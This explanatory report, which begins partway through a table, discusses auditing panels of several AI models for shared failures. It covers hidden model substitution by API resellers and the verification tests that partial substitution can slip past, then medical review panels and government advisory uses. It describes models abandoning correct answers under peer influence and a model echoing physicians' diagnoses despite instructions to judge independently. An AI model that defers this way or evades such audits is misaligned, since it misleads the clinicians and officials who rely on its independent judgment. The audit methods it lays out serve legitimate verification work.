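| Location of the ten markers | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
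|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's document store | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Search index X | 7 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Search index Y | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five members read the store, Members 1, 2 and 4 use index X, and Members 3 and 5 use index Y. Finding no repeats in ten attempts is weaker evidence than finding seven repeats, because a member with none could still pass on up to 26% of what index X contains, at 95% confidence.

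These markers show what members can read, but not whether they would repeat a false page's claim over a correct one's. A second set can test this by pairing a correct file with a false one, for example one that gives the treaty's 60-day deadline and one that gives 90 days. If all five members answer 90, one false file is enough to make the whole panel wrong.

### Finding out which model answers

AI products from different companies can run on the same developer's models. At the time of the audits in *LLMs as information warriors?* (October 2023 and May 2024), Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the free version of Perplexity ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so a user who compared the two was comparing OpenAI models.

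A host may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where requests go, unlike services such as OpenRouter that disclose their routes. They checked 24 offerings from three resellers with a fingerprinting program, which compares replies with those of known models. In 11 cases the closest match was not the advertised model. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. A panel that included "GPT-5" from one of them and GLM-4-9B from another provider might have contained the same model twice.

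A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee normal answers, either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model's fingerprint, yet they got only about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. On a question about a patient in labour who asked to transfer to another hospital, Google's service answered correctly in all three runs, while all three resellers gave the same wrong option every time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The resellers may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting, and 11 of the 17 shadow APIs in the wider study ran on open-source routing software, mainly one program and its offshoot.

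### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

To check a host, an auditor can compare its replies with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both sides. They measure how similar two replies to one prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same character, then calculate

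distance = similarity within the trusted copy's replies + similarity within the host's replies − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 30% of positions on average, two replies from the host match at 32%, and a reply from the trusted copy matches one from the host at 24%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.24, or 0.14. It would be about zero if both sides ran the same model in the same way. A program then shuffles the replies between the two groups many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 0.14.

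In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial offerings of Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Compression or a faulty setting would also produce a difference, so the 11 hosts were not necessarily using another model.

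Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, devised a test that is harder for a dishonest host to recognise. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the host, once each, and generates 100 replies to each prompt with the trusted copy. A program scores every reply by how high its tokens rank in likelihood under the trusted copy, then finds where the host's reply to each prompt falls among the 100 others. If the models are the same, these positions spread evenly from lowest to highest, so clustering at one end indicates that the host's model differs from the trusted copy.

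| | Model equality testing | Rank-based uniformity test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25 | 100 |
| Replies to each prompt from the host | About 10 | 1 |
| Replies to each prompt from the trusted copy | About 10 | 100 |
| Access to the trusted copy | Replies | Weights, or token probabilities |

Both tests missed most substitutions when the substitute was an 8-bit quantized version of the advertised Gemma or Mistral model. This matters less for a panel than for a customer who paid for the full version, because a model quantized this mildly will probably make much the same mistakes.

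One is partial substitution, in which a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies replaced 10% of the replies in batches of 200. After they adjusted both tests to tolerate the different settings that honest hosts use, neither detected anything. Their own method looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It detected 10% substitution with a median power of 99% across 16 combinations of models and settings. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, it never detected the substitution.

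False alarms can be just as damaging, since an auditor may accuse an honest supplier. In one of Zhu, Ye and colleagues' cases, a host left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every later character by one position, so model equality testing reported a difference every time. Restoring the space removed most of these reports. Hosts that add their own standing instructions also cause false alarms. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such instructions led model equality testing to reject the correct model 67% of the time and the rank-based test to do so 53% of the time. The paper's alternative test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it chooses. This test rejected the correct model 7% of the time.

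Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, but an auditor checking a reseller can compare it with the developer's own service. If that service is also under suspicion, the auditor has nothing to compare it with. A pass applies only to the prompts, number of queries and method of comparison used in the test. Hasan (2026) makes this argument about a similar problem in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*. A pass may also soon be out of date, because a host can change its model the next day.

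### Checking whether two members are the same model

An equality test is the wrong tool for deciding whether two panel members are secretly one model. If it finds no difference, the auditor has good reason to suspect that they are. But a difference doesn't clear them, because one model run with two sets of instructions or at two levels of compression would also test as different. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

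Fingerprinting suits this purpose better because it identifies which known model each member most resembles. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompt models for random numbers and strings. The outputs are never truly random, and their patterns differ from model to model. When 30% of requests went to a substitute whose patterns differed enough from the original model's, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. It could also identify the substitute if the auditor had already collected samples from it. An auditor can fingerprint all five members and check whether two of them match the same model.

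The suppliers' routing logs are still the best evidence. They can show which model and host handled each request, and whether a router switched to a fallback model when the first choice was busy. If two members have the same fallback, one model may answer for both on busy days without anyone noticing.

### Instructions that push every member the same way

Suppose the models on the treaty panel all have the standing instruction "Report a conflict only if the treaty text is explicit." Five separate models may follow it and all miss a conflict that follows from two clauses read together. The shared prompt may have had this effect in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The errors of Kohli's nine judges were more alike when the judges were asked to reason step by step.

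The auditor measures the effect by putting the same questions to the same members and changing only the instruction. One version should be neutral and another lean the opposite way. The results below are invented and assume a test on 200 settled disputes.

| Instruction | Members unanimously miss a conflict | Members unanimously report a false conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "Report a conflict only if the treaty text is explicit" | 14 | 1 |
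| "State whether the rule conflicts with the treaty" | 6 | 3 |
| "Report a conflict unless the treaty clearly permits the rule" | 2 | 12 |

The neutral wording would prevent more than half of the missed conflicts. To see whether chance could explain that, the auditor compares the results question by question. Suppose nine of the 14 missed conflicts disappear under the neutral wording and one new missed conflict appears. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. The auditor should also run the original instruction twice to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

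The panel still missed six conflicts under the neutral wording, and these need another explanation, such as a shared text or a hard question. The third instruction shows that changing the wording can replace one kind of unanimous mistake with another. The official has to either decide which kind does more harm, or give members different instructions and treat disagreement as a reason to consult a lawyer.

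Settings can have the same effect. If the application cuts every document off after 20 pages, no member will receive an exception on page 23, however different the models are. The auditor can test for this by moving the exception to the first page and asking again.

### Members that see one another's answers

Some systems let members read one another's answers and revise their own. This can correct mistakes, but it can also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Five independent members that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions often disagree, but their unanimous answers are almost never wrong. If the members instead compare answers and the minority always gives way, the panel is unanimous on every question, and about one unanimous answer in 117 is wrong. The majority is exactly as accurate as before, but the official can no longer see the disagreements that marked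 the doubtful questions.

Real models don't always give in to one another, and discussion sometimes helps. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that copies of a model that read and criticised one another's answers did better at arithmetic and factual questions, and sometimes reached a correct answer that none of them had given at first. More recent experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from having several answers rather than discussing them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that, on seven benchmarks, a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gains that earlier work had credited to debate. In the paper's mathematical model, discussion alone doesn't change a member's expected chance of being right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could even lower accuracy, because models often abandoned a correct answer after reading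 another model's faulty reasoning.

An auditor should log every member's first answer before the members exchange answers, and score the panel on those first answers. The auditor should also score the final answers separately, and count how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If discussion turns 34 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones, the panel has a net gain of only 4 right answers from 64 changes, and an official using the panel may prefer to see the original disagreement.

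The log should contain each member's full input, because answers can pass between members without a formal discussion. For example, one member may save its notes in a shared document store, where another finds them. In OpenRouter's Fusion, each member gives a separate first answer that the auditor can score, but the reviewer in Microsoft's Critique never gives one.

The auditor can test how readily members defer to each other by inserting a wrong answer under another member's name and counting how many members adopt it. For comparison, the auditor can repeat the same questions with a correct answer inserted. Members that respond to good arguments should adopt the correct answer much more often than the wrong one. If they adopt both equally often, they are deferring, and their later agreement adds no evidence to their first answers.

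### A channel map for five members

The auditor can put the findings for the invented treaty panel into one table. The marker test identified the search indexes and the document store, fingerprinting showed that Members 1 and 3 run on the same model under different brands, and the rest came from the logs.

| | Model | Route | Search index | Document store | Instructions | Sees another's answer first |
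|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | P | Router R | X | Ministry's | Standard | No |
| Member 2 | Q | Router R | X | Ministry's | Standard | No |
| Member 3 | P | Direct | Y | Ministry's | Standard | No |
| Member 4 | S | Router R | X | Ministry's | Standard | Yes, Member 1's |
| Member 5 | T | Direct | Y | Ministry's | Standard | No |

For each possible fault, the auditor lists the members it could mislead and those left to contradict them.

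| Fault | Members it could mislead | Members left to contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file in the ministry's store | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| Leading instruction | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| False page in index X | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| False page in index Y | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Router R substitutes a weaker model | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| False belief in Model P | 1, 3, and 4 through Member 1's answer | 2, 5 |

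The panel has five names and four models but only two search indexes, so any three members include two that use the same index. There are therefore at most two separate paths to an answer, such as those of Members 2 and 5, and only one when the auditor also counts the store and the instructions.

Giving Member 5 its own instructions and the treaty's official text instead of the ministry's store would restore a second path at little cost, because Members 2 and 5 would then share nothing on the map. Hiding Member 1's answer from Member 4 would cost nothing and would keep an error in Model P from spreading to a third member. Adding a sixth model that uses Router R, index X and the ministry's store would cost more without adding a separate path.

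The map shows where a mistake could spread, but not how often it does. Two paths that look separate could also share an undisclosed parent model. The auditor should run the same error tests on Members 2 and 5 as on any other pair, and redraw the map whenever a supplier changes a model, a route or an index.

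## Auditing a medical review panel

Hospitals have an advantage over the official with the import rule, because a biopsy, an operation or the patient's recovery often reveals the right answer within weeks. Their clinicians can also judge each case for themselves, so an auditor can measure whether the models' mistakes coincide with the clinicians' as well as with one another's. The auditor should first establish how many models a product contains, because many medical products described as a "panel", "consortium" or "second opinion" have only one.

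### What hospitals and payers use in 2026

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of doctors discussing a case. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials, in a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. But according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, a single language model plays all five doctors. One of them is assigned to challenge the others, but because it runs on the same model, it shares any false fact the model has learned about a drug.

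Buyers could easily mistake MAI-DxO's five roles for separate models. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduces the system and, in the next sentence, stresses the importance of "orchestrating multiple language models". The roles added little accuracy at first. The Decoder reports that MAI-DxO reached 79.9% with OpenAI's o3, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone, though it cut the average cost of a diagnosis from $7,850 to $2,397. Microsoft has since tried the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and much of the improvement came from better underlying models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). An auditor should ask whether any version combines several companies' models in one diagnosis. The results so far come from simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says a hospital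 study is planned.

Twelve US health systems formed a Diagnostic AI Consortium in August 2026, but its members are hospitals, and they work with one supplier, Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium*, 2026). Mercy Hospital also uses Aidoc's software as a second check on scans, as Lowe describes in *‘Second set of eyes’ can save patients’ lives*. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports on a tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi. At Mercy and in Nairobi, one supplier's product checks a person's work.

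Oxford University's oncology department and Microsoft have built three AI agents for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. The agents summarise patients' charts, determine the cancer's stage and draft treatment plans, according to Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action*, which announced a hospital pilot for early 2026. They divide up the work rather than each answering the same question, so a mistake about the stage could carry over into the plan.

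Public payers use AI to review requests for treatment. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, that refused an 83-year-old man a steroid injection for his back three times. He learned only after the third refusal that AI had made the decision. If one model assessed all three requests, the later refusals were weak evidence that the first was right. An auditor would need the payer's contractor to disclose how many models the tool uses.

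None of these accounts documents a panel in which models from several companies answer the same medical question separately. A hospital can build one or adapt a general product such as OpenRouter's Fusion, but most of the evidence on how such a panel would perform comes from experiments.

### Seven systems and 32 hard cases

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with an X-ray or other image. They chose cases with a feature likely to defeat a system that relies on familiar patterns, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook. A surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades.

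The best systems passed 8 of the 32 cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second opinion from another vendor "is rarely an independent check".

That conclusion may be right, but systems that fail this often would also often fail together by chance. If their errors were independent, multiplying the seven failure rates shows that all seven would fail on about 6 cases, compared with the 11 observed. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, against 66.8% expected by chance. That gives an error consistency of only 0.23, compared with 0.78 for the two larger models in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

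Difficulty could also explain the excess. No physicians answered the cases, so nobody knows how many of the 11 would also have been too hard for doctors. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the systems' training data explains the shared failures, but they didn't test this. Some systems may also share a model. The list included both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft's earlier chatbot ran on an OpenAI model.

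The multiple-choice results probably overstate how often the systems would choose the same wrong treatment without a list of options, because several of the wrong options came from the systems' own written answers. In one neck case, all seven systems passed when they wrote their own answers, but only one passed when choosing from a list. An auditor should therefore ask questions in the form that clinicians will use.

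Systems that fail the same case can give different wrong answers. All seven failed the case of a 73-year-old woman with a painful artificial knee, but some placed a supposed fracture in the thigh bone and others in the shin. A doctor who compared their answers would have seen that something was wrong, but would have had no such warning on the hip X-ray. No system expressed doubt on any case it failed.

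Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small, and its cases too difficult by design, to show how often a panel fails in everyday practice. Even for cases like these, the 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 20% to 52%. If 1% of a hospital's cases were this hard and all panel members failed together on a third of them, those failures would amount to about one case in 300, in addition to any shared failures on ordinary cases. To use the ClinEdge result, a hospital therefore has to know how many of its own cases are similar.

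### Three models reading the same article

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested how often three-member panels unanimously choose the same wrong answer, and whether giving the models documents makes this less common. They used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In another, they also read text retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In a third, they read a clinician's explanation that supported the correct answer, plus one distracting sentence.

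The table shows the number of unanimous wrong answers for three of the four panels.

| Members | Question only | Retrieved text | Clinician's explanation with a distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | 15 | 11 | 3 |

Retrieval raised the majority accuracy of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek panel from 85.5% to 87%, but the number of unanimous wrong answers also rose, from 14 to 18. With retrieval, the majority was right on 174 questions and wrong on 26, and all three models agreed on 18 of the 26 wrong answers. The panel was unanimously right at most 174 times, so at least 9% of its unanimous answers (18 of 192) were wrong.

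All three members had read the same retrieved text, so they shared a source as well as whatever they had in common from training. But a change of four questions could be chance, and unanimous errors fell in the panel of Qwen models. The results don't show that retrieval generally makes panels worse, but a hospital can't assume that retrieval will remove unanimous errors.

The clinician's explanations helped far more, but no hospital could reproduce this condition, because the writers knew the correct answers. An auditor can still use it as a diagnostic test. If a panel answers correctly when given a good explanation but fails with the hospital's own search results, better documents may help more than adding another model.

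Many of the worst mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200, more than half of the 34 models that Wind and colleagues tested individually chose an answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement. On one of these, all 34 were wrong and 33 chose a dangerous answer. The models' confidence, measured by how consistently they repeated an answer, was little help in spotting such errors. When the models answered without documents, it averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for dangerous ones. An audit that reports only average accuracy could miss a small group of patients for whom the whole panel is usually wrong.

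### Clinicians as members of the panel

Adding a clinician to a panel may help more than adding another model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written case descriptions. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and the difference was especially large when both members of a pair were wrong.

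Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses and missed the correct one in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time. A panel of all five models was more accurate than 85% of the physicians, but adding even one physician improved the panel.

This sample is far larger than ClinEdge's, but it doesn't represent everyday practice either. The cases came from an online platform whose editors may favor instructive ones, and Zöller and colleagues warn that very difficult cases and very common, straightforward ones may both be underrepresented. The benefit they measured is probably an upper limit for clinics. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also several generations old. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models make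 more similar mistakes, which is a reason to repeat the comparison with current models.

Clinicians also make the same mistakes as each other. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Simulated committees of these people reached 70.5% by majority vote, short of the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent. Clinicians and models can also fail on the same cases. In breast screening, lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose tend to be hard for AI too. A hospital therefore needs to measure how often its own clinicians and the models it plans to use fail on the same cases.

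### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit for one clinician and one model. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. The auditor then gives a fixed version of the model the same information and grades both answers against a standard chosen in advance.

An experiment reanalysed in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how a hospital might keep doctors' unaided judgments separate from those made with AI advice. Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 video clips, each showing one growth in the bowel, and diagnosed the growths without AI advice. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same growths with it. Laboratory analysis of the tissue established the correct diagnoses independently of the doctors and the AI.

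The results of a paired-error audit go into four cells. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases per 1,000 (9.5% of 7.5%). In the audit, both are wrong in 15 per 1,000, or 2.1 times as many. The error correlation is only about 0.10, so a correlation that looks negligible can double joint failures when the clinician and the model are both fairly accurate.

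The model is still a useful check because it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. If the two give the same diagnosis in all 15 joint failures, they agree on 860 cases and are wrong in 15 of those, or 1.7%, well below the clinician's overall error rate of 9.5%. The hospital would be mistaken to treat the two opinions as independent, but their dependence alone is not a reason to reject the model.

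Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who judges the case independently. In the example, that is at least 140 of every 1,000 cases. They also recommend a stricter limit on joint failures that could cause serious harm. If such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 would contain only about ten. That is enough to detect a glaring problem but too few to estimate a rate precisely.

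Payers need a different answer key. An insurer could use the outcomes of appeals, but those cover only the refusals that patients contest. To cover the remaining decisions, an auditor would have to sample approvals and uncontested refusals and ask specialists to decide each case without seeing the tool's recommendation.

### Why 1,000 cases are rarely enough

A hospital might decide to reject a model if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors, the threshold that Amoei and colleagues use as an example. At the error rates in the table, this threshold is 0.855% of cases. The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the audit is inconclusive, and the hospital has to grade more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

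Even a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits. The upper end of the interval falls below 0.855% only if the audit finds at most two joint failures, and about seven are expected. Nearly all the other audits would be inconclusive. With 20,000 cases, the limit is about 145 joint failures and the expected number is 142 or 143, so the pair would pass in 60% of audits.

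Few hospitals could grade 20,000 cases, but they may not need to. The ratio test needs that many because it has to distinguish independent errors from errors that are only slightly related. A hospital may care more about how many patients both parties misdiagnose. If an audit of 1,000 cases finds seven joint failures, the hospital can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that the joint failure rate is below 1.5%.

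An absolute limit also stops an inaccurate pair from passing just because their errors are independent. If a clinician and a model are each wrong in 30% of cases, independently, both will be wrong in 9%. With enough cases they would pass the ratio test, even though they would both be wrong about the same patient far more often than the pair in the table. Amoei and colleagues guard against this by also requiring the model to be accurate enough by itself.

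### Extending the audit to several models

The following method for a panel of models is a new proposal that goes beyond Amoei and colleagues' paper, and it needs testing. The auditor runs each model separately on the same cases, without showing it the clinician's answer or the other models' answers. Three models and a clinician produce 16 possible combinations of right and wrong answers, and five models and a clinician produce 64. Most combinations would contain too few cases to be informative, so the auditor groups the combinations by what the clinician would see.

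The results for three models and 1,000 cases might look like this:

| The models' answers | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 760 | 50 |
| Some correct | 105 | 28 |
| All wrong, with different diagnoses | 10 | 4 |
| All wrong, with the same diagnosis | 30 | 13 |

The models are unanimous in 853 cases and wrong in 43 of them, or 5%. In 30 of those 43 cases the clinician is right, and the patient's safety depends on the clinician not deferring to the three models. In the other 13 the clinician is wrong too, about three times the number expected if the clinician's errors were unrelated to the panel's unanimous errors. The auditor should check how often the clinician made the same wrong diagnosis as the models, because in those cases nobody would object.

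The table also helps a hospital decide whether a panel is worth having. At least one model is right in 78 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. Suppose the best model alone is right in 70 of them and wrongly contradicts the clinician in 75 cases that the clinician gets right. Adding the second and third models catches eight more mistakes, but raises the number of cases in which at least one model wrongly contradicts the clinician from 75 to 145. Whether the extra models are worth using depends on how serious the eight mistakes are and how much time the hospital's second clinicians have.

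The auditor should repeat the count for urgent cases and for each specialty with enough patients. A panel that works well for chest infections may be unanimously wrong about a rare bone disease. If the joint failures cluster in one group, the hospital can stop using the panel for that group and keep using it for the rest.

### Who answers first

If the model is given the clinician's opinion, its agreement can be nearly worthless as evidence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians used a customised GPT-4. In one group the model assessed the case first, while in the other physicians wrote down their diagnoses and pasted them in with the case.

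The model was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's input, but when it answered second, it repeated all of the physician's initial diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases (48%). When it answered first, its list happened to include all of a comparable physician's diagnoses in only 1 of 29 (3%). The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers decided on this analysis after noticing the pattern, but the difference is still hard to dismiss.

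A hospital can avoid this problem without making the model answer first. The clinician records a diagnosis, and the software sends the model only the facts of the case. The software shares neither answer until both are recorded. An auditor can confirm this from the logs, including any notes attached to the case.

Clinicians also defer to models. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI. The auditor should therefore repeat the paired-error audit with clinicians using the panel. In the invented example, the auditor would count how many of the 30 correct clinicians change their minds when all three models make the same wrong diagnosis.

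The order that best preserves separate opinions may not produce the best final decisions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the model went second and 85% when it went first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the model-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps alone. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed its work to the other. Recording separate answers before discussing them would let a hospital keep much of this benefit and still measure real agreement.

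### Auditing again after an update

An update can make a model more accurate overall but worse at catching a clinician's mistakes. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 7.5% to 5%, but the number of cases that both the model and the clinician get wrong rises from 15 to 20 in 1,000. The model now catches 75 of the clinician's 95 mistakes, down from 80. Amoei and colleagues call this kind of change "complementarity drift" and recommend a new audit after any significant version change or sign of harm.

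With five models from five suppliers, updates could come almost every month. The hospital can reduce the work by reusing its graded cases, because the clinicians' unaided judgments on them don't change and only the updated model has to answer again. The cases must stay out of the suppliers' training data, and the hospital should add recent ones as its patients and treatments change. Rerunning old cases can't show whether clinicians have begun to defer more, so the hospital also needs regular samples from actual use.

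Sharma and colleagues found that some systems gave different answers to the same case on different dates, so the auditor should also run the old version twice before the update, for comparison.

### What the rules require

Amoei and colleagues know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires developers or hospitals to measure whether a model and a clinician fail on the same cases. They add that guidance from the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls for human oversight and continued monitoring, but includes no method for measuring shared errors before a hospital starts using a model. The FDA document they cite is a January 2025 draft with recommendations for manufacturers.

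Regulators' interest in human oversight gives hospitals a reason to test people and AI together. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that such tests fit regulatory requirements better than contests between doctors and machines. But testing only the combined result can hide shared errors. A team may score 95% because the clinician and the model correct each other's mistakes, or because the clinician accepts whatever the model proposes.

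The rules for payers are less clear, because Amoei and colleagues' review covers clinical AI but not insurers' rules. Requiring a doctor to approve every refusal would not by itself show whether the doctor and the tool make the same mistakes. An auditor would have to check each insurance program's rules and ask for the paired results even if no rule requires them.

For now, a hospital can best get the evidence through its contract. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to demand records of how a model fails, the logs needed for a paired-error audit, and the right to run the model silently on real cases before clinicians see its answers. They know of no hospital that has published the four-cell results for a language model and the hospital's own unaided clinicians, so a buyer can't yet compare its results with anyone else's.

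## Auditing advice to governments, where answers often cannot be checked

A ministry may never learn whether a different policy would have worked better, whereas a hospital usually learns what was wrong with a patient. A tribunal may eventually decide whether an import rule breached a treaty, but it won't decide whether the rule was worth the higher prices. An auditor can still test much of a panel's advice, but should first check whether the government is actually using a panel.

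### What governments do with language models in 2026

Many of the documented uses involve sorting what the public has written. The British government's Consult tool identifies topics in consultation responses and shows them to policy staff on dashboards, according to *Consult*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The tool's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), has a waiting list and gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout across government. The Department for Transport developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute and tested it blind against human analysts. Local planning authorities have tried another tool, PlanAI. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) says PlanAI supports officers' expertise and does not replace it.

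Other tools come closer to giving advice. Policy Atlas, from the British charity Nesta, finds and summarises evidence on policy questions. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care have taken part in trials of the tool.

In the United States, officials compare models to choose one. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched a platform called USAi in August 2025, and GSA's *AI in action* (2025) says it lets agencies test leading models before picking a tool. FedTech (2025) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the suppliers. GSA has since announced a project with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop clearer tests for the platform. Those tests could also show which models fail on the same questions, if agencies kept each model's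 answer to each question rather than only its total score.

Canada has come closer to using a panel. Its industry department, ISED, received about 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 people in an October 2025 consultation on AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) says the department analysed them with models from four companies (Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash). It used the same approach on 32 reports from an expert task force. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. The report doesn't say whether all four models sorted the same responses, as a panel would, or each did a different job.

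ISED says the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the department didn't explain its prompts or how it defined success. If the 90% figure is right, up to 6,460 responses could still be in the wrong category. That would hardly affect the most popular themes, but it could hide a view held by 1% of respondents, or about 646 responses. The task force also included Cohere's chief AI officer, so a Cohere model may have helped to summarise a report by one of the company's own executives. Nothing suggests that the model favoured that report, but ISED could easily check by redoing the summary without it.

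Panels for policy advice are still mostly a proposal. In a blog post in *AI in Government*, prue (2025) recommends "ensemble governance", in which several different models inform critical decisions and a person stays in charge. The post also describes a hypothetical crisis in which several governments' models all misread a military drill as preparation for war.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

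The best-known example of models agreeing on a policy involves the tariffs that President Trump announced on April 2, 2025. Confino (2025) reported in Fortune that the US trade representative's office acknowledged basing each country's rate on the US trade deficit with that country divided by US imports from it. The White House then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%. If a country sold $100 billion of goods to the United States and bought $40 billion, the deficit would be $60 billion, the ratio 60% and the tariff 30%.

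Users of the social network X soon noticed that chatbots suggested much the same method. According to Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025), the technology site The Verge reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of it "with remarkable consistency". Dawn reports that The Verge tried the users' wording itself. A post reproduced in TMZ's *Theories Swirl White House Used A.I. to Calculate Newest Tariffs* (2025) names GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Grok. The similarity is well documented, but it doesn't prove that the White House used a chatbot.

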